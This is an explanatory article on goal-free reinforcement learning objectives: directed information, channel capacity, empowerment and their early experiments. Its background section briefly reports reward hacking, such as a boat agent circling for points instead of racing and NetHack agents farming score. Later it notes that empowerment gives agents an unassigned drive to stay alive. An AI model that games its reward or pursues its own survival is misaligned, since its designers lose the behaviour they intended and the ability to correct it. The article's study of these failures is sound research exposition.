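# Maximising the information an agent sends to its environment, without a set goal

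## Background: agents, rewards and channels

In reinforcement learning, a branch of artificial intelligence, a program called the agent learns by trial and error to maximise its total numerical reward. The designer sets the goal by choosing the reward, such as a point for winning a game or for each empty can a cleaning robot brings back. Since 2005, some researchers have worked on a substitute that does not require a set goal. They reward the agent for how much its actions influence what happens next, and they measure that influence in bits, the unit engineers use for how much information a telephone line or radio link can carry. The idea combines older theories of decisions over time and communication through noise.

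### The loop of state, action and reward

Sutton and Barto (2018), in the textbook chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, describe the standard setting, in which an agent interacts with its environment in steps. At step $t$ the environment is in a state $S_t$ and the agent picks an action $A_t$. One step later the agent receives a reward $R_{t+1}$ and the environment is in a new state $S_{t+1}$. The probabilities $p(s', r \mid s, a)$ specify how likely each next state $s'$ and reward $r$ are after action $a$ in state $s$. The process is a *Markov decision process* if, once the current state and action are known, the earlier history adds no information about the next step. Sutton and Barto treat this as a requirement on the state, which must include everything about the past that affects the future. For a ball flying through still air, position and velocity together meet this requirement,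 but position alone does not.

The word "agent" has a narrower meaning here than in ordinary speech. Anything the agent cannot change at will is part of the environment, including a robot's motors and sensors and the calculation of its reward, even when a chip inside the robot performs it. This convention matters for a theory of influence because it determines what counts as an action and what counts as an effect.

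A *policy* is the rule, possibly random, by which the agent picks an action in each situation; $\pi(a \mid s)$ stands for the probability of action $a$ in state $s$. A good policy collects reward over the long run, and the usual measure of the long run is the discounted return

$$G_t = R_{t+1} + \gamma R_{t+2} + \gamma^2 R_{t+3} + \dots = R_{t+1} + \gamma G_{t+1},$$

where the discount $\gamma$ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. With $\gamma = 0$ only the next reward matters. With $\gamma = 0.9$, an endless stream of one point per step is worth 10 points in all.

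The *value* $v_\pi(s)$ of a state is the return that the agent can expect if it starts there and follows $\pi$. Because each return is one reward plus a discounted copy of the next return, values obey a recursion, the Bellman equation:

$$v_\pi(s) = \sum_a \pi(a \mid s) \sum_{s', r} p(s', r \mid s, a)\,\bigl[r + \gamma\, v_\pi(s')\bigr].$$

In words, the value of a state is the average, over actions and outcomes, of the immediate reward plus the discounted value of the next state. Sutton and Barto illustrate this with an agent that moves at random on a grid of 25 squares, with $\gamma = 0.9$. A move off the edge gives a reward of −1 and leaves the agent in place. One special square gives a reward of 10 and another gives 5. The four neighbours of the centre square have values 2.3, 0.7, 0.4 and −0.4, which average 0.75. Moving to any of them from the centre gives no reward, so the centre's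 value is 0.9 × 0.75, or about 0.7. The square that gives a reward of 10 has a value of only 8.8, because it sends the agent to a square from which it will probably bump into the edge. The equation thus reduces a calculation over the whole future to one over a single step, and an information objective can have the same recursive form.

### Why leave the target out

Everything above depends on somebody writing down the right reward, which is difficult. Sutton and Barto warn against rewarding a chess program for capturing pieces, since it may learn to do that even when it loses the game. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) collects 26 cases of learning systems that surprised their makers, many of which earned reward without doing what was intended. In the boat-racing game CoastRunners, researchers used the game's own score as the reward. Their agent found a lagoon where it could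 circle and knock over three targets each time they reappeared. It caught fire, hit other boats and never finished the race, but scored on average 20 percent more than human players.

Even careful designers who know what they want can run into these failures. In the dungeon game NetHack, the true goal is to fetch an amulet from the bottom of the dungeon and return to the surface, which is easy to detect. But agents achieve this so rarely that they can't learn from a reward for it alone. Designers therefore reward the game score instead. At a NetHack competition in 2021, many high-scoring agents stayed in the early levels and killed monsters there, which raised their scores but brought them no closer to the amulet.

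A reward without a target is still a formula, and an agent can satisfy it in ways its designer did not foresee. The collection by Dharna and colleagues also includes an agent that was rewarded for seeing unfamiliar things in the game Pokémon Red and ended up farming flowers. With a target-free reward, though, the designer does not have to describe a particular task.

Another reason to do without a set goal is that the task may not exist yet, even where rewards are easy to write. Ji, Levine and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Empowerment*, ask where an agent should go if it knows only that someone will soon give it a task. Tiomkin and Tishby (2017), in *A Unified Bellman Equation for Causal Information and Value*, use the example of a firehouse. Nobody knows which block will burn, so the planner looks for the site with the shortest average travel time to every block. People make such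 judgements all the time without simulating how each option would turn out. For example, Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013) remark in *Empowerment* that most people would rather own a corkscrew than not, even when they have no bottle to open.

The third motive comes from animal behaviour. Organisms in nature receive no reward function, as Belikov (2026) notes in *Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning*, and bumblebees will roll small balls about with nothing to gain from it. Salge and colleagues argue that survival and reproduction give feedback too rarely to shape a response to every situation, so organisms may have evolved general-purpose drives that stand in for fitness. An animal that touches fire pulls back because it feels pain, not because it has estimated its risk of death. This is a reasonable case for built-in drives of some kind, but a much weaker one for influence in particular,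 since pain, hunger and curiosity fit the description equally well. Salge and colleagues themselves offer the link between influence and animal behaviour as a hypothesis.

### Measuring influence in bits

Removing the reward from a Markov decision process leaves $p(s' \mid s, a)$, the probability of each next state given the present state and action. For a fixed present state, this is a table of the probability of each outcome for each action. Communication engineers call such a table a *channel*. A symbol is sent through it, and noise may change what is received. We can then describe an agent's influence on its surroundings by how much information the output provides about the input, which Claude Shannon worked out how to measure for telegraphs and telephones in 1948.

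His starting point was *entropy*, a measure of uncertainty. For a random quantity $X$ it is

$$H(X) = -\sum_x p(x) \log_2 p(x).$$

A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit, and ten equally likely outcomes have about 3.32 bits. A coin that lands heads nine times in ten has only 0.47 bits, because a bet on heads will usually win. *Conditional entropy*, $H(Y \mid X)$, is the uncertainty that remains about $Y$ for someone who already knows $X$, averaged over the values of $X$. The difference between the two is the *mutual information*,

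$$I(X; Y) = H(Y) - H(Y \mid X),$$

the number of bits that one quantity tells about the other.

An agent can press "on" or "off" to control a lamp with an unreliable switch. Nine times in ten, the lamp ends up as the button indicates, whatever it was doing before. Each press conveys less than 0.9 bits, and *A Mathematical Theory of Communication* (Shannon, 1948) explains why with the example of a line that carries 1,000 binary symbols a second and gets 1 in 100 wrong. The line delivers fewer than 990 bits a second because the receiver doesn't know which symbols are wrong. Subtracting that uncertainty from 1,000 leaves 919. If the output had nothing to do with the input, the line would deliver no information, since the receiver could do as well by flipping a coin. Counting correct symbols would still give 500 bits a second, because half would be right by chance.

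For the lamp, then, the uncertainty to subtract is that of a 90/10 coin, 0.469 bits, however the agent behaves. What does depend on behaviour is how uncertain the lamp is to begin with:

| How often the agent presses "on" | Entropy of the lamp | Entropy of the lamp once the press is known | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always | 0.469 | 0.469 | 0 |
| Three times in four | 0.881 | 0.469 | 0.412 |
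| Half the time | 1.000 | 0.469 | 0.531 |

In the first row, the agent always presses "on", which keeps the lamp lit 90 percent of the time. That may be just what its owner wants, but the mutual information is zero. Someone who watches the lamp learns nothing about the press, because the press was already certain.

The last row is the best that any mixture of presses can achieve. This maximum is the *channel capacity*,

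$$C = \max_{p(x)} I(X; Y),$$

and for a two-way switch that fails with probability $f$ it equals $1 - h(f)$, where $h(f)$ is the entropy of a coin with bias $f$. With $f = 0.1$ that gives $1 - 0.469$, or about 0.53 bits. MacKay (2003), who works through the same channel as a faulty disk drive in his textbook on information theory, shows what the number means in practice. If the drive corrupts one bit in ten, storing everything three times and taking a majority vote brings the errors down to about 3 percent. Getting them down to one in a million billion by repetition alone takes about sixty drives. Shannon proved that cleverer codes can do it with two, because one half is less than 0.53, provided the blocks of data are long enough. In the same sense, an agent could use the lamp to send a nearly error-free message at any rate below 0.53 bits per press, given enough presses.

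If the lamp is replaced with a screen of 10,000 black and white dots, each set at random at every step regardless of what the agent does, the entropy of the picture is 10,000 bits whether or not the agent's action is known. The mutual information is therefore zero for every policy, and so is the capacity. A reward for unpredictable pictures would be at its highest in front of this screen. Mutual information does not reward this randomness because, as Belikov spells out, it is the variety of what can happen next minus the part of that variety that the agent's action does not account for. In a world without noise, the subtracted term is zero and the capacity is the logarithm of the number of possible outcomes. An agent on an open grid that can step in four directions has a capacity of $\log_2 4$, or 2 bits.

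Mutual information is symmetric, so it measures how strongly two things are related but not which affects which. This becomes a problem once an agent can see. Belikov gives the example of an agent that always turns left in one room and right in another. Its actions share a lot of information with the rooms, but only because the room determines the action, and the turns may not change anything. When an agent sees and acts over a long period, mutual information mixes the influence of states on actions with that of actions on states. *Directed information* separates them by counting only the dependence that runs forward in time from the actions to the states.

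### The central idea and three questions about it

Instead of a reward set by a designer, an agent can receive credit for how much information passes from its actions into the states that follow. An agent that maximises this quantity should end up where its choices most affect what happens next, and so be ready for whatever goal it is later given. Tiomkin and Tishby propose roughly this, with directed information as the quantity. *Empowerment*, an older and better-known related measure, uses the capacity of the channel from actions to later states or observations.

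The first sentence is a definition and the second is a conjecture, but discussions of the subject often fail to distinguish them. It helps to separate three questions.

The formula measures an agent's influence. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig, 2026) describes goals as "completely absent" from this information-theoretic measure. Researchers using it must still choose how many steps ahead to look, whether to count only the final state or everything on the way, and whether to score what the agent does or the most it could do.

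Suppose the lamp is in one room of a house and the noise screen is in another. An agent that maximises the measure might walk to the lamp and stay within reach of the switch, or it might stand there and press the two buttons in an unpredictable mixture. Ji and colleagues illustrate the same distinction between having control and exerting it with a hiker, who can climb to a peak and remain there, with every trail open, or can set off down one trail after another. Versions of the objective differ in which of these they reward, so the resulting agents behave differently.

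Maximising influence need not help an agent reach a goal. Salge and colleagues concede that an agent that maximises influence will not go to the state somebody wants it to reach if it would have little influence there. Or suppose the lamp's switch is rewired to do the opposite of what the button indicates nine times in ten. The capacity is still 0.53 bits, since an inverted signal is as informative as a straight one, but a person who presses "on" without knowing about the rewiring now gets light only one time in ten. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues prove a general result of this kind, in which swapping the outcomes of different goals leaves the information unchanged but reduces the chance of attaining any of them to zero.

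## Directed information: how much of what happens is due to the actions

Suppose somebody tosses a fair coin twice. Before each toss, an agent that cannot affect the coin holds up a card that reads "heads" or "tails". The first card always reads "heads", and the second repeats the result of the first toss. The second card therefore shows how the first toss came out, so the cards and the tosses have one bit of mutual information. That bit went from the coin to the card, so the agent sent no information to the coin.

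A reward for mutual information would therefore encourage an agent to copy things it cannot influence. Over 100 tosses, the same routine earns 99 bits, and even a perfectly reliable lamp switch would allow at most 100 bits.

This can happen only if the agent looks before it acts. An agent acts *open-loop* if it fixes all its actions in advance, and *closed-loop* if it responds to what it observes along the way. Capdepuy (2010) points out in *Informational Principles of Perception-Action Loops and Collective Behaviours* that the usual formula for the information between actions and outcomes is valid only in the open-loop case.

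### Using only the actions so far

Let the agent start in a known state $S_1$ and take actions $A_1$ to $A_n$, with state $S_{t+1}$ coming after action $A_t$. Write $A$ for the whole sequence of actions and $S$ for the states that follow, $S_2$ to $S_{n+1}$. Ordinary conditional probability treats every action as evidence about every state, including actions that the agent took later:

$$p(s \mid a) = \prod_{t=1}^{n} p(s_{t+1} \mid s_{1:t},\, a_{1:n}).$$

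*Causal conditioning*, which has a double bar as its symbol, uses only the actions up to that time:

$$p(s \,\|\, a) = \prod_{t=1}^{n} p(s_{t+1} \mid s_{1:t},\, a_{1:t}).$$

If the second card in the coin game reads "tails", the first toss was tails, so ordinary conditioning gives tails a probability of 1 for that toss. Causal conditioning leaves the probability at one half, because the agent had shown only the first card when the coin fell.

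Each kind of conditioning has its own entropy. The two tosses have 2 bits of entropy to begin with. Ordinary conditioning on the cards brings this down to 1 bit, while causal conditioning leaves it at 2. *Directed information* is the formula for mutual information with the causal entropy in place of the ordinary one:

$$I(A \to S) = H(S) - H(S \,\|\, A) = \sum_{t=1}^{n} I(A_{1:t};\, S_{t+1} \mid S_{1:t}).$$

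Suppose an observer has seen all the states so far and is predicting the next one. Each term of the sum is the number of bits by which the prediction improves when the observer also learns the actions so far. In the coin game both terms are zero. The information theorist James Massey gave the definition in this form in 1990, for any two sequences. He numbered them so that output $Y_t$ follows input $X_t$, so his terms are $I(X_{1:t}; Y_t \mid Y_{1:t-1})$.

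All the arrows here follow Massey's convention and point to the sequence whose uncertainty goes down. In equation 11 of their paper, Tiomkin and Tishby define the information from $X$ to $Y$ as $H(X) - H(X \,\|\, Y)$, which by Massey's convention is the information from $Y$ to $X$, but two equations later they use Massey's direction.

### Information forward and information back

The probability of everything that happens is a product of two causally conditioned parts:

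$$p(a, s) = \prod_{t=1}^{n} p(a_t \mid a_{1:t-1},\, s_{1:t}) \;\times\; \prod_{t=1}^{n} p(s_{t+1} \mid s_{1:t},\, a_{1:t}).$$

The first product is the agent's policy in its most general form, with a memory of everything so far. The second describes the environment and stays the same whatever the policy. Dividing both sides by $p(a)\,p(s)$, taking logarithms and averaging turns the left side into the mutual information and the right side into a sum:

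$$I(A; S) = \underbrace{\sum_{t=1}^{n} I(A_{1:t};\, S_{t+1} \mid S_{1:t})}_{\text{forward, actions to states}} + \underbrace{\sum_{t=2}^{n} I(S_{1:t};\, A_t \mid A_{1:t-1})}_{\text{backward, states to actions}}.$$

This is the conservation law of directed information. The backward part includes a delay because it pairs each action only with earlier states. Tsur, Sabag and colleagues (2026), in *Directed Information*, check the law on a sequence that copies random bits one step late, which is the coin game at any length. For two tosses, the one bit of mutual information is the sum of 0 bits forward and 1 bit backward. Neither part can be negative, so directed information never exceeds mutual information. Directed and mutual information are equal when the backward part is zero, as with open-loop actions.

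Most agents both influence their surroundings and respond to them. For example, suppose an agent makes two button presses on the lamp whose "on" and "off" buttons work nine times in ten. It picks the first button at random with equal chances. The table compares three ways to pick the second.

| Second press | Mutual information | Forward | Backward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Again at random | 1.062 | 1.062 | 0 |
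| The same button as before | 0.742 | 0.742 | 0 |
| Whatever the lamp now shows | 1.000 | 0.531 | 0.469 |

Copying the lamp scores higher than repeating the first press on mutual information, but it scores the lowest of the three on directed information. The repeated press still carries about 0.21 bits, because the first press sometimes didn't work and the second gives an observer another hint about what the agent chose.

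The copying agent's second press is useful, since it keeps the lamp as it was nine times in ten. But it adds no directed information, because an observer who has just seen the lamp already knows which button the agent will press. Similarly, a thermostat that switches on the heating whenever the room falls below 20 degrees sends zero bits, however well it controls the temperature. So directed information measures what is "due to the actions" in a restricted sense, counting only the effects of choices that the earlier states had not already settled.

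The law also limits the forward and backward parts together, because they add up to the mutual information, which cannot exceed the entropy of the actions. For two presses with two buttons, that entropy is at most 2 bits. In *Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment*, Abel, Bowling and colleagues (2025) use the flow of information from observations to actions to define plasticity, which is how much an agent's experience shapes it. They prove that an agent's plasticity and its influence can conflict.

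### From Marko to Kramer

The idea goes back to Hans Marko, who in the 1960s wanted a theory of communication in which both sides send messages. An English version appeared in 1973. Tsur and colleagues recount that he applied it to a pair of monkeys, treating each animal's actions as a sequence of symbols. In one pattern, which he called "dictator", one monkey both produced more information of its own and passed more to the other than it received. Marko also discussed the conservation of information, which Massey later formalised.

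Marko defined his measure as the information that one party's past gives about the other's next symbol, beyond what the other's own past gives, in the limit of an infinitely long past. Massey summed the terms over a finite stretch of time and included the current input $X_t$, where Marko had used only earlier inputs. The statistician Cosma Shalizi compares the two definitions in an online notebook, *Directed Information and Transfer Entropy* (2021), and notes that Massey called his own a "slight modification" of Marko's. Including the current input makes a large difference for an agent, because the sum would otherwise leave out the latest action, which usually affects the next state most.

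Massey was interested in channels with feedback, where the sender can see what came out at the other end. In his 1998 doctoral thesis, Gerhard Kramer introduced causal conditioning and extended the theory to networks in which several parties send at once. Neuroscientists and physicists often use a measure related to directed information, called *transfer entropy*, which uses a limited window of the past and excludes the current input.

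Alexander Klyubin, who studied agents, had found a formula equivalent to Massey's by 2007 without knowing of it. Capdepuy, who extended Klyubin's work on empowerment, made the connection and rewrote the theory in Massey's terms.

### Watching an action and forcing it

Directed information has a precise link to cause and effect. Tsur and colleagues, drawing on work by Maxim Raginsky, show that if an experimenter overrides the agent and forces a whole sequence of actions, the states follow exactly the causally conditioned distribution $p(s \,\|\, a)$. For example, forcing the second card to read "tails" has no effect on the first toss, though seeing the agent show "tails" would have revealed it. The backward part of the conservation law is the average gap between what an observer would predict from watching the actions and what would happen if somebody forced them.

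The result assumes that nothing outside the two sequences affects both of them. Suppose an agent carries an umbrella whenever a reliable weather forecast predicts rain. The umbrella comes before the rain and helps to predict it. If the forecast is not part of the recorded state, the directed information from umbrella to rain will be positive, and getting the time order right does not change that. In *Directed Information and Transfer Entropy*, Shalizi's first impulse is to reject all such measures as accounts of causation because they seem to ignore hidden common causes, though he adds that Raginsky's paper has made him less confident about this.

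An agent can avoid this problem by including the forecast in its state. Once the observer knows the forecast, the umbrella adds no information about the rain, and the term drops to zero. A Markov decision process requires the state to include such information, so directed information is reliable in that setting. It may be less reliable for a robot that learns from camera images, which may leave some of that information out.

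### One term per step

In a Markov decision process with visible states the sum also becomes much simpler. Each term is a difference between two entropies:

$$I(A_{1:t};\, S_{t+1} \mid S_{1:t}) = H(S_{t+1} \mid S_{1:t}) - H(S_{t+1} \mid S_{1:t},\, A_{1:t}).$$

Take the second entropy first. Given the current state and action, the rest of the history drops out, which leaves $H(S_{t+1} \mid S_t, A_t)$.

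The first entropy belongs to an observer who does not see the actions and has to guess them from the states. If the policy depends only on the current state, older states don't help with the guess, and what remains is $H(S_{t+1} \mid S_t)$. The difference between the two is a mutual information again, so

$$I(A \to S) = \sum_{t=1}^{n} I(A_t;\, S_{t+1} \mid S_t).$$

If the policy uses its memory, older states may help predict the next action, which lowers the first entropy, and the directed information can fall below this sum. But for every policy with a memory, there is one without that takes each action with the same probability in each state at each time. It visits the same states with the same probabilities, so it has the same sum, and its directed information equals that sum because older states don't help predict its actions. An agent that wants to maximise directed information therefore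 gains nothing by remembering earlier states. Tsur and colleagues give the matching result for communication channels, where the best sender needs to look only at the last output.

Capdepuy shows why the condition on $S_t$ is essential, using a device equivalent to a button that toggles a lamp. If the lamp was equally likely to be on or off beforehand, an observer who sees it only afterwards learns nothing about whether the agent pressed the button. An observer who also saw it beforehand can tell for certain. An agent that presses half the time therefore sends one bit to the second observer and none to the first.

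For a particular state $s$, the term splits into

$$I(A_t;\, S_{t+1} \mid S_t = s) = H(S_{t+1} \mid S_t = s) - H(S_{t+1} \mid S_t = s,\, A_t),$$

which is again the variety of outcomes minus the noise. The policy affects both. Suppose an agent can either leave a lamp alone or press a faulty toggle that works half the time. If it always presses, the lamp is as uncertain as possible, at 1 bit, but all of that is noise and the difference is zero. If it presses half the time, the variety is 0.811 bits and the noise 0.5, which leaves 0.311. The best it can do is to press 40 percent of the time, for 0.322 bits. Maximising the term thus makes the agent act unpredictably while holding back somewhat from actions with unpredictable results.

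### The capacity of a channel with feedback

Communication theory gives the maximum a concrete meaning. A sender has a message and chooses each input after looking at the message and at all the outputs so far. The receiver sees only the outputs. *Feedback capacity* is the highest rate at which the sender can get messages through with a chance of error that shrinks towards zero as the transmissions get longer. Massey proved that no scheme can beat the maximum directed information per step. Later researchers showed that suitable codes reach this limit when the channel has finitely many internal states and the sender can get from any of them to any other:

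$$C_{\text{fb}} = \lim_{n \to \infty} \frac{1}{n} \max_{p(a \| s)} I(A \to S).$$

The maximum is over all policies, with or without memory. Directed information correctly gives the coin game a capacity of zero, since holding up cards in front of a coin cannot send a message. Mutual information in the same formula would give 1 bit per toss.

The maximum directed information is the most information an agent could encode in the states of the world for a reader who knows its code but never sees its actions. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues use Massey's bound to limit what an observer can learn about someone's private goal. The goal can affect the states only through the actions, so the states cannot reveal more bits about it than the directed information from actions to states.

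Shannon showed that feedback, which lets the sender see the results of its actions, does not raise the capacity of a channel without memory, so watching the unreliable lamp leaves its capacity at 0.531 bits per press. Feedback can help when an action's effect depends on the current state. Capdepuy describes a line of three cells on which an agent can step left, step right or stay. From either end the agent can reach two cells, which allows 1 bit, and from the middle it can reach three, which allows 1.58 bits. It cannot send 1.58 bits at every step, because choosing equally among the three options in the middle takes it to an end two times in three. The best long-run rate is $\log_2(1 + \sqrt{2})$, or about 1.27 bits per step.

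That rate is the same wherever the agent starts, so it can't help the agent decide where to be. Comparing places requires a finite number of steps or a discount on later ones. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues note that in a world without noise, the maximum over a fixed horizon is the logarithm of the number of distinguishable paths. With two moves, an agent at the end of Capdepuy's line has five paths, or 2.32 bits, and an agent in the middle has seven, or 2.81 bits.

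## Empowerment and the idea of keeping options open

Empowerment depends only on where an agent could end up, whereas counting paths gives the agent credit for every state it could pass through on the way. Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv introduced empowerment in 2005 in *All Else Being Equal Be Empowered*, drawing partly on the board game Othello. A player who doesn't know the best move does well to keep as many moves available as possible, and they proposed that an agent with no particular task should likewise seek situations where it could do many different things.

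Their definition uses a channel whose input is a whole sequence of $n$ actions and whose output is the state at the end:

$$\mathcal{E}_n(s) = \max_{p(a_1, \dots, a_n)} I(A_{1:n};\, S_{n+1} \mid S_1 = s).$$

The agent draws a sequence of actions at random and carries it out open-loop, meaning without reacting to what happens along the way. An observer then tries to work out from the final state which sequence it was. Empowerment is the number of bits the observer learns about the sequence when the agent draws sequences with the probabilities that maximise that number. Later versions let the agent respond to events as it acts.

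Leaving out the states in between can change how positions compare. On Capdepuy's line of three cells, the middle offers the most paths for two moves. But two moves are enough to reach all three cells from anywhere, so two-step empowerment is $\log_2 3$, or 1.58 bits, in every cell. The middle has higher empowerment than the ends only with a single move.

In the original definition, the output is the agent's own sensor readings at the end, which may contain less than the full state of the world. The companion paper from the same year, *Empowerment: A Universal Agent-Centric Measure of Control*, illustrates this with someone turning the page of a book. Turning it with the left or right hand counts as one action for an agent that sees only the page, but as two for an agent that also feels its hands.

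### Counting end states

In a deterministic world there is no noise to subtract, so the agent only has to make the end state as uncertain as possible. It can do this by picking one sequence for each reachable state and giving them all the same probability, which yields

$$\mathcal{E}_n(s) = \log_2(\text{number of different end states within reach in } n \text{ steps}).$$

On an infinite empty grid, an agent that can stay put or step in four directions can reach $2n^2 + 2n + 1$ cells in $n$ steps. In five steps it can reach 61 cells, or 5.93 bits. There are 3,125 sequences of five actions, but sequences that end in the same cell count as one.

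Klyubin and colleagues then put a box on the grid. A box that doesn't move blocks some routes, so five-step empowerment drops near it, to as low as 5.86 bits. A box that the agent can push raises empowerment, to 7.79 bits in the best cells, because the agent can then bring about roughly 220 different combinations of its own position and the box's. The formula is the same in both cases and includes nothing specific to boxes.

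The result also depends on the sensor. If the agent can push the box but can't perceive where it is, empowerment is 5.93 bits everywhere, as if there were no box. Whoever chooses the sensor therefore strongly influences what attracts the agent, even without setting a goal. Salge and colleagues suggest using the choice of sensor deliberately, for example by computing empowerment from a location sensor alone to get an agent to move around.

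### Calculating empowerment when there is noise

Counting no longer works once the outcomes of different actions overlap. The usual method in that case is the Blahut–Arimoto algorithm, which Suguru Arimoto and Richard Blahut published independently in 1972. It starts with any mixture of actions and repeatedly improves it.

In a small example, a lamp is off, and the agent can either leave it alone or press a faulty toggle that works half the time.

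1. Give every action the same probability, here one half. Other starting mixtures also work, but no action may start at zero, because the later steps only multiply these probabilities.
2. Work out how likely each outcome is under the mixture, $q(s) = \sum_a p(a)\, p(s \mid a)$. The lamp comes on with probability 0.25 and stays off with probability 0.75.
3. For each action, measure how much its outcomes stand out from that average: $d(a) = \sum_s p(s \mid a) \log_2 \frac{p(s \mid a)}{q(s)}$. Leaving the lamp alone gives $\log_2(1/0.75) = 0.415$. Pressing gives $\tfrac12 \log_2(0.5/0.75) + \tfrac12 \log_2(0.5/0.25) = 0.208$.
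4. Multiply each probability by $2^{d(a)}$, which gives 0.667 for leaving and 0.577 for pressing. Divide both by their sum so that they add up to 1. Pressing now has a probability of 0.464.
5. Go back to step 2 with the new mixture. The average of $d(a)$ under a mixture is its mutual information, and the algorithm stops when this hardly changes any more.

| Round | Probability of pressing | $d$(leave) | $d$(press) | Mutual information |
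|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.500 | 0.415 | 0.208 | 0.311 |
| 2 | 0.464 | 0.381 | 0.244 | 0.317 |
| 3 | 0.441 | 0.359 | 0.271 | 0.320 |
| Limit | 0.400 | 0.322 | 0.322 | 0.322 |

Each round shifts probability towards the action whose results are easier to recognise. As that action becomes more common, its results stand out less. In the limit, the results of both actions stand out equally, and no further shift can increase the information sent.

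The calculation rarely needs too many rounds. Fasoulakis (2024), in *Revisit the Arimoto-Blahut Algorithm*, proves that for any small fixed error, the number of rounds needed grows no faster than the logarithm of the logarithm of the number of inputs. But every round goes through the whole table of inputs and outcomes, and in an empowerment calculation each input is a sequence of actions. With five possible actions at each of ten steps, there are already almost ten million sequences.

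### From a number to behaviour

Empowerment belongs to a state, so an agent still needs a rule for turning it into actions. Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv (2008), in *Keep Your Options Open*, used a greedy one. The agent predicts which states each available action could lead to, calculates the empowerment of each of those states, and takes the action with the highest expected result:

$$a^* = \arg\max_a \sum_{s'} p(s' \mid s, a)\, \mathcal{E}_n(s').$$

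After one step, the agent repeats the whole calculation. It therefore looks $1 + n$ steps ahead, one for the action it is about to take and $n$ for the empowerment of the resulting state.

This formula involves two easily confused kinds of action. The sequences inside $\mathcal{E}_n(s')$ are *probing actions*, which the agent tries out only in its model of the world, while $a^*$ is the action it carries out. Salge and colleagues stress that the mixture of probing actions that attains the channel capacity differs from the mixture of actions that an empowerment-driven agent performs.

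On the line of three cells, with $n = 1$, the best probing mixture is very different from the agent's actual behaviour. In the middle cell, the mixture gives one third each to left, right and stay. An agent that starts at the left end moves to the middle, where its empowerment is higher, and stays there because a step either way would lower it. Its behaviour is entirely predictable, so the directed information from its actions to the states is zero.

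Capdepuy expects an agent that is the only source of noise to move to a state of high empowerment and stop there. If something else pushes it away, it should return, much as a body restores its temperature.

To follow this rule, the agent needs a model good enough to try out many action sequences from states it isn't in, and most of the 2008 experiments relied on a simulation that the researchers could reset at will. A greedy agent can also get stuck, because it won't cross a region of low empowerment to reach a better one beyond its view. Capdepuy addresses this by treating empowerment as an ordinary reward and planning ahead with the Bellman equation. Ji and colleagues defined their agent this way and tested it in a small grid where a key at the top of a hallway gives access to closed areas. The agent starts at the bottom of the hallway, fetches the key and carries it to the centre of the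 room.

### Staying on the hill and walking down it

Capdepuy's thesis distinguishes the information an agent could send from the information it does send. Ji and colleagues call these *potential empowerment* and *effective empowerment*. In their version, the agent draws a label $Z$ at random and follows the policy that belongs to it, which they call a skill. Effective empowerment is what a later state $S_+$ reveals about the label,

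$$\mathcal{E}_{\text{eff}}(\pi, s) = I^{\pi}(Z;\, S_+ \mid s),$$

and potential empowerment is the most that any set of skills could achieve from the same state. The "later state" is the one at a random stopping time, and the discount determines how far ahead that tends to be.

Two agents trained on a simulated hill that is easier to descend than to climb. One received potential empowerment as its reward and went to the top, where the most routes were open to it. The other maximised effective empowerment and learned a set of skills, each of which took a different way down.

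The contrast is starker on a simpler hill, where four one-way trails lead from the summit to four valleys that nobody can leave. An agent on the summit can take any of the trails or stay, so it has five possible outcomes, or 2.32 bits. In a valley it has only one, or zero bits. An agent that seeks potential empowerment stays on the summit forever and sends no information. An agent that maximises effective empowerment over the next step chooses among the five outcomes with equal probability. This sends 2.32 bits, but four times in five the agent ends up in a valley with no influence left.

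Researchers describe both agents as "empowerment-maximising". Belikov points out that, strictly speaking, no policy can maximise empowerment, because the state, the world's dynamics and the available actions determine it. He uses the phrase for training an agent to come close to the capacity in whatever state it is in and also to visit states where the capacity is high. On the simple hill, an agent can't keep doing both, so a result about one of these agents may be false of the other. This matters in practice because, according to Ji and colleagues, the skill-learning methods that work in large environments maximise effective empowerment.

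### What the first experiments found

The earliest test of whether high empowerment marks good places used a maze of 10 by 10 cells. Klyubin and colleagues calculated each cell's empowerment with horizons of 1, 2, 5 and 10 steps, and compared it with the average length of the shortest path from that cell to all the others. With ten steps, empowerment ranged from 4.50 to 6.41 bits, which means an agent could reach about 23 cells from the worst cell and 85 from the best. Cells with high empowerment tended to have short average distances, so an agent that looks only ten steps ahead could find places central to the whole maze.

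The evidence for this was one maze and a scatter plot, without a correlation coefficient. Salge and colleagues report that Tom Anthony and others later found a similar relation in the world with the pushable box and in random networks. The relation did not hold when the box was beyond the agent's horizon. Any local measure should have this limitation, since a place can offer few options within ten steps and a great many at the eleventh.

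The two measures can also disagree for a good reason. If a predator enters the maze, average distances stay the same, but empowerment changes, provided the model treats death as a state in which every action has the same effect. Empowerment is zero in that state, so the agent has a reason to stay alive even though nobody gave it survival as a goal.

A horizon that is too short or too long can hide differences between cells. With one step, an agent in a cell with walls just beyond its reach has as much empowerment as one in an open field. With a hundred steps, it could get from any of the maze's 100 cells to any other, so every cell would have an empowerment of $\log_2 100$, or 6.64 bits, and the agent would have no reason to prefer one to another. Salge and colleagues call this the "Tragedy of the Greek Gods", after beings so powerful that nothing in the world makes a difference to them.

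The best-known experiment in the 2008 paper uses a cart with a pole hinged to its top. The agent can push the cart left or right with a force of 10 newtons. Its sensor reports the angle of the pole after ten pushes, sorted into 101 bins. Klyubin and colleagues ran all 1,024 sequences of ten pushes from 625 slightly different starting points around each state and calculated the capacity with Blahut's algorithm.

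For a pole at rest, empowerment is highest when the pole is upright. Beyond a certain angle, empowerment drops abruptly to zero because the pole will fall whatever the agent does. Balancing a pole is a standard exercise in control engineering, and the greedy agent managed it even though balancing was not part of its objective.

Empowerment is up to 0.07 bits higher when the pole leans to one side while swinging back towards the vertical than when it is upright. The agent doesn't settle in these leaning states because it can neither reach them by its own pushes nor hold the pole in them. The balancing therefore comes from the physics of the cart together with the greedy rule, and could not have been predicted exactly from a map of empowerment alone. The choice of sensor also helped, since the agent got credit only for influencing the pole's angle, not the cart's position.

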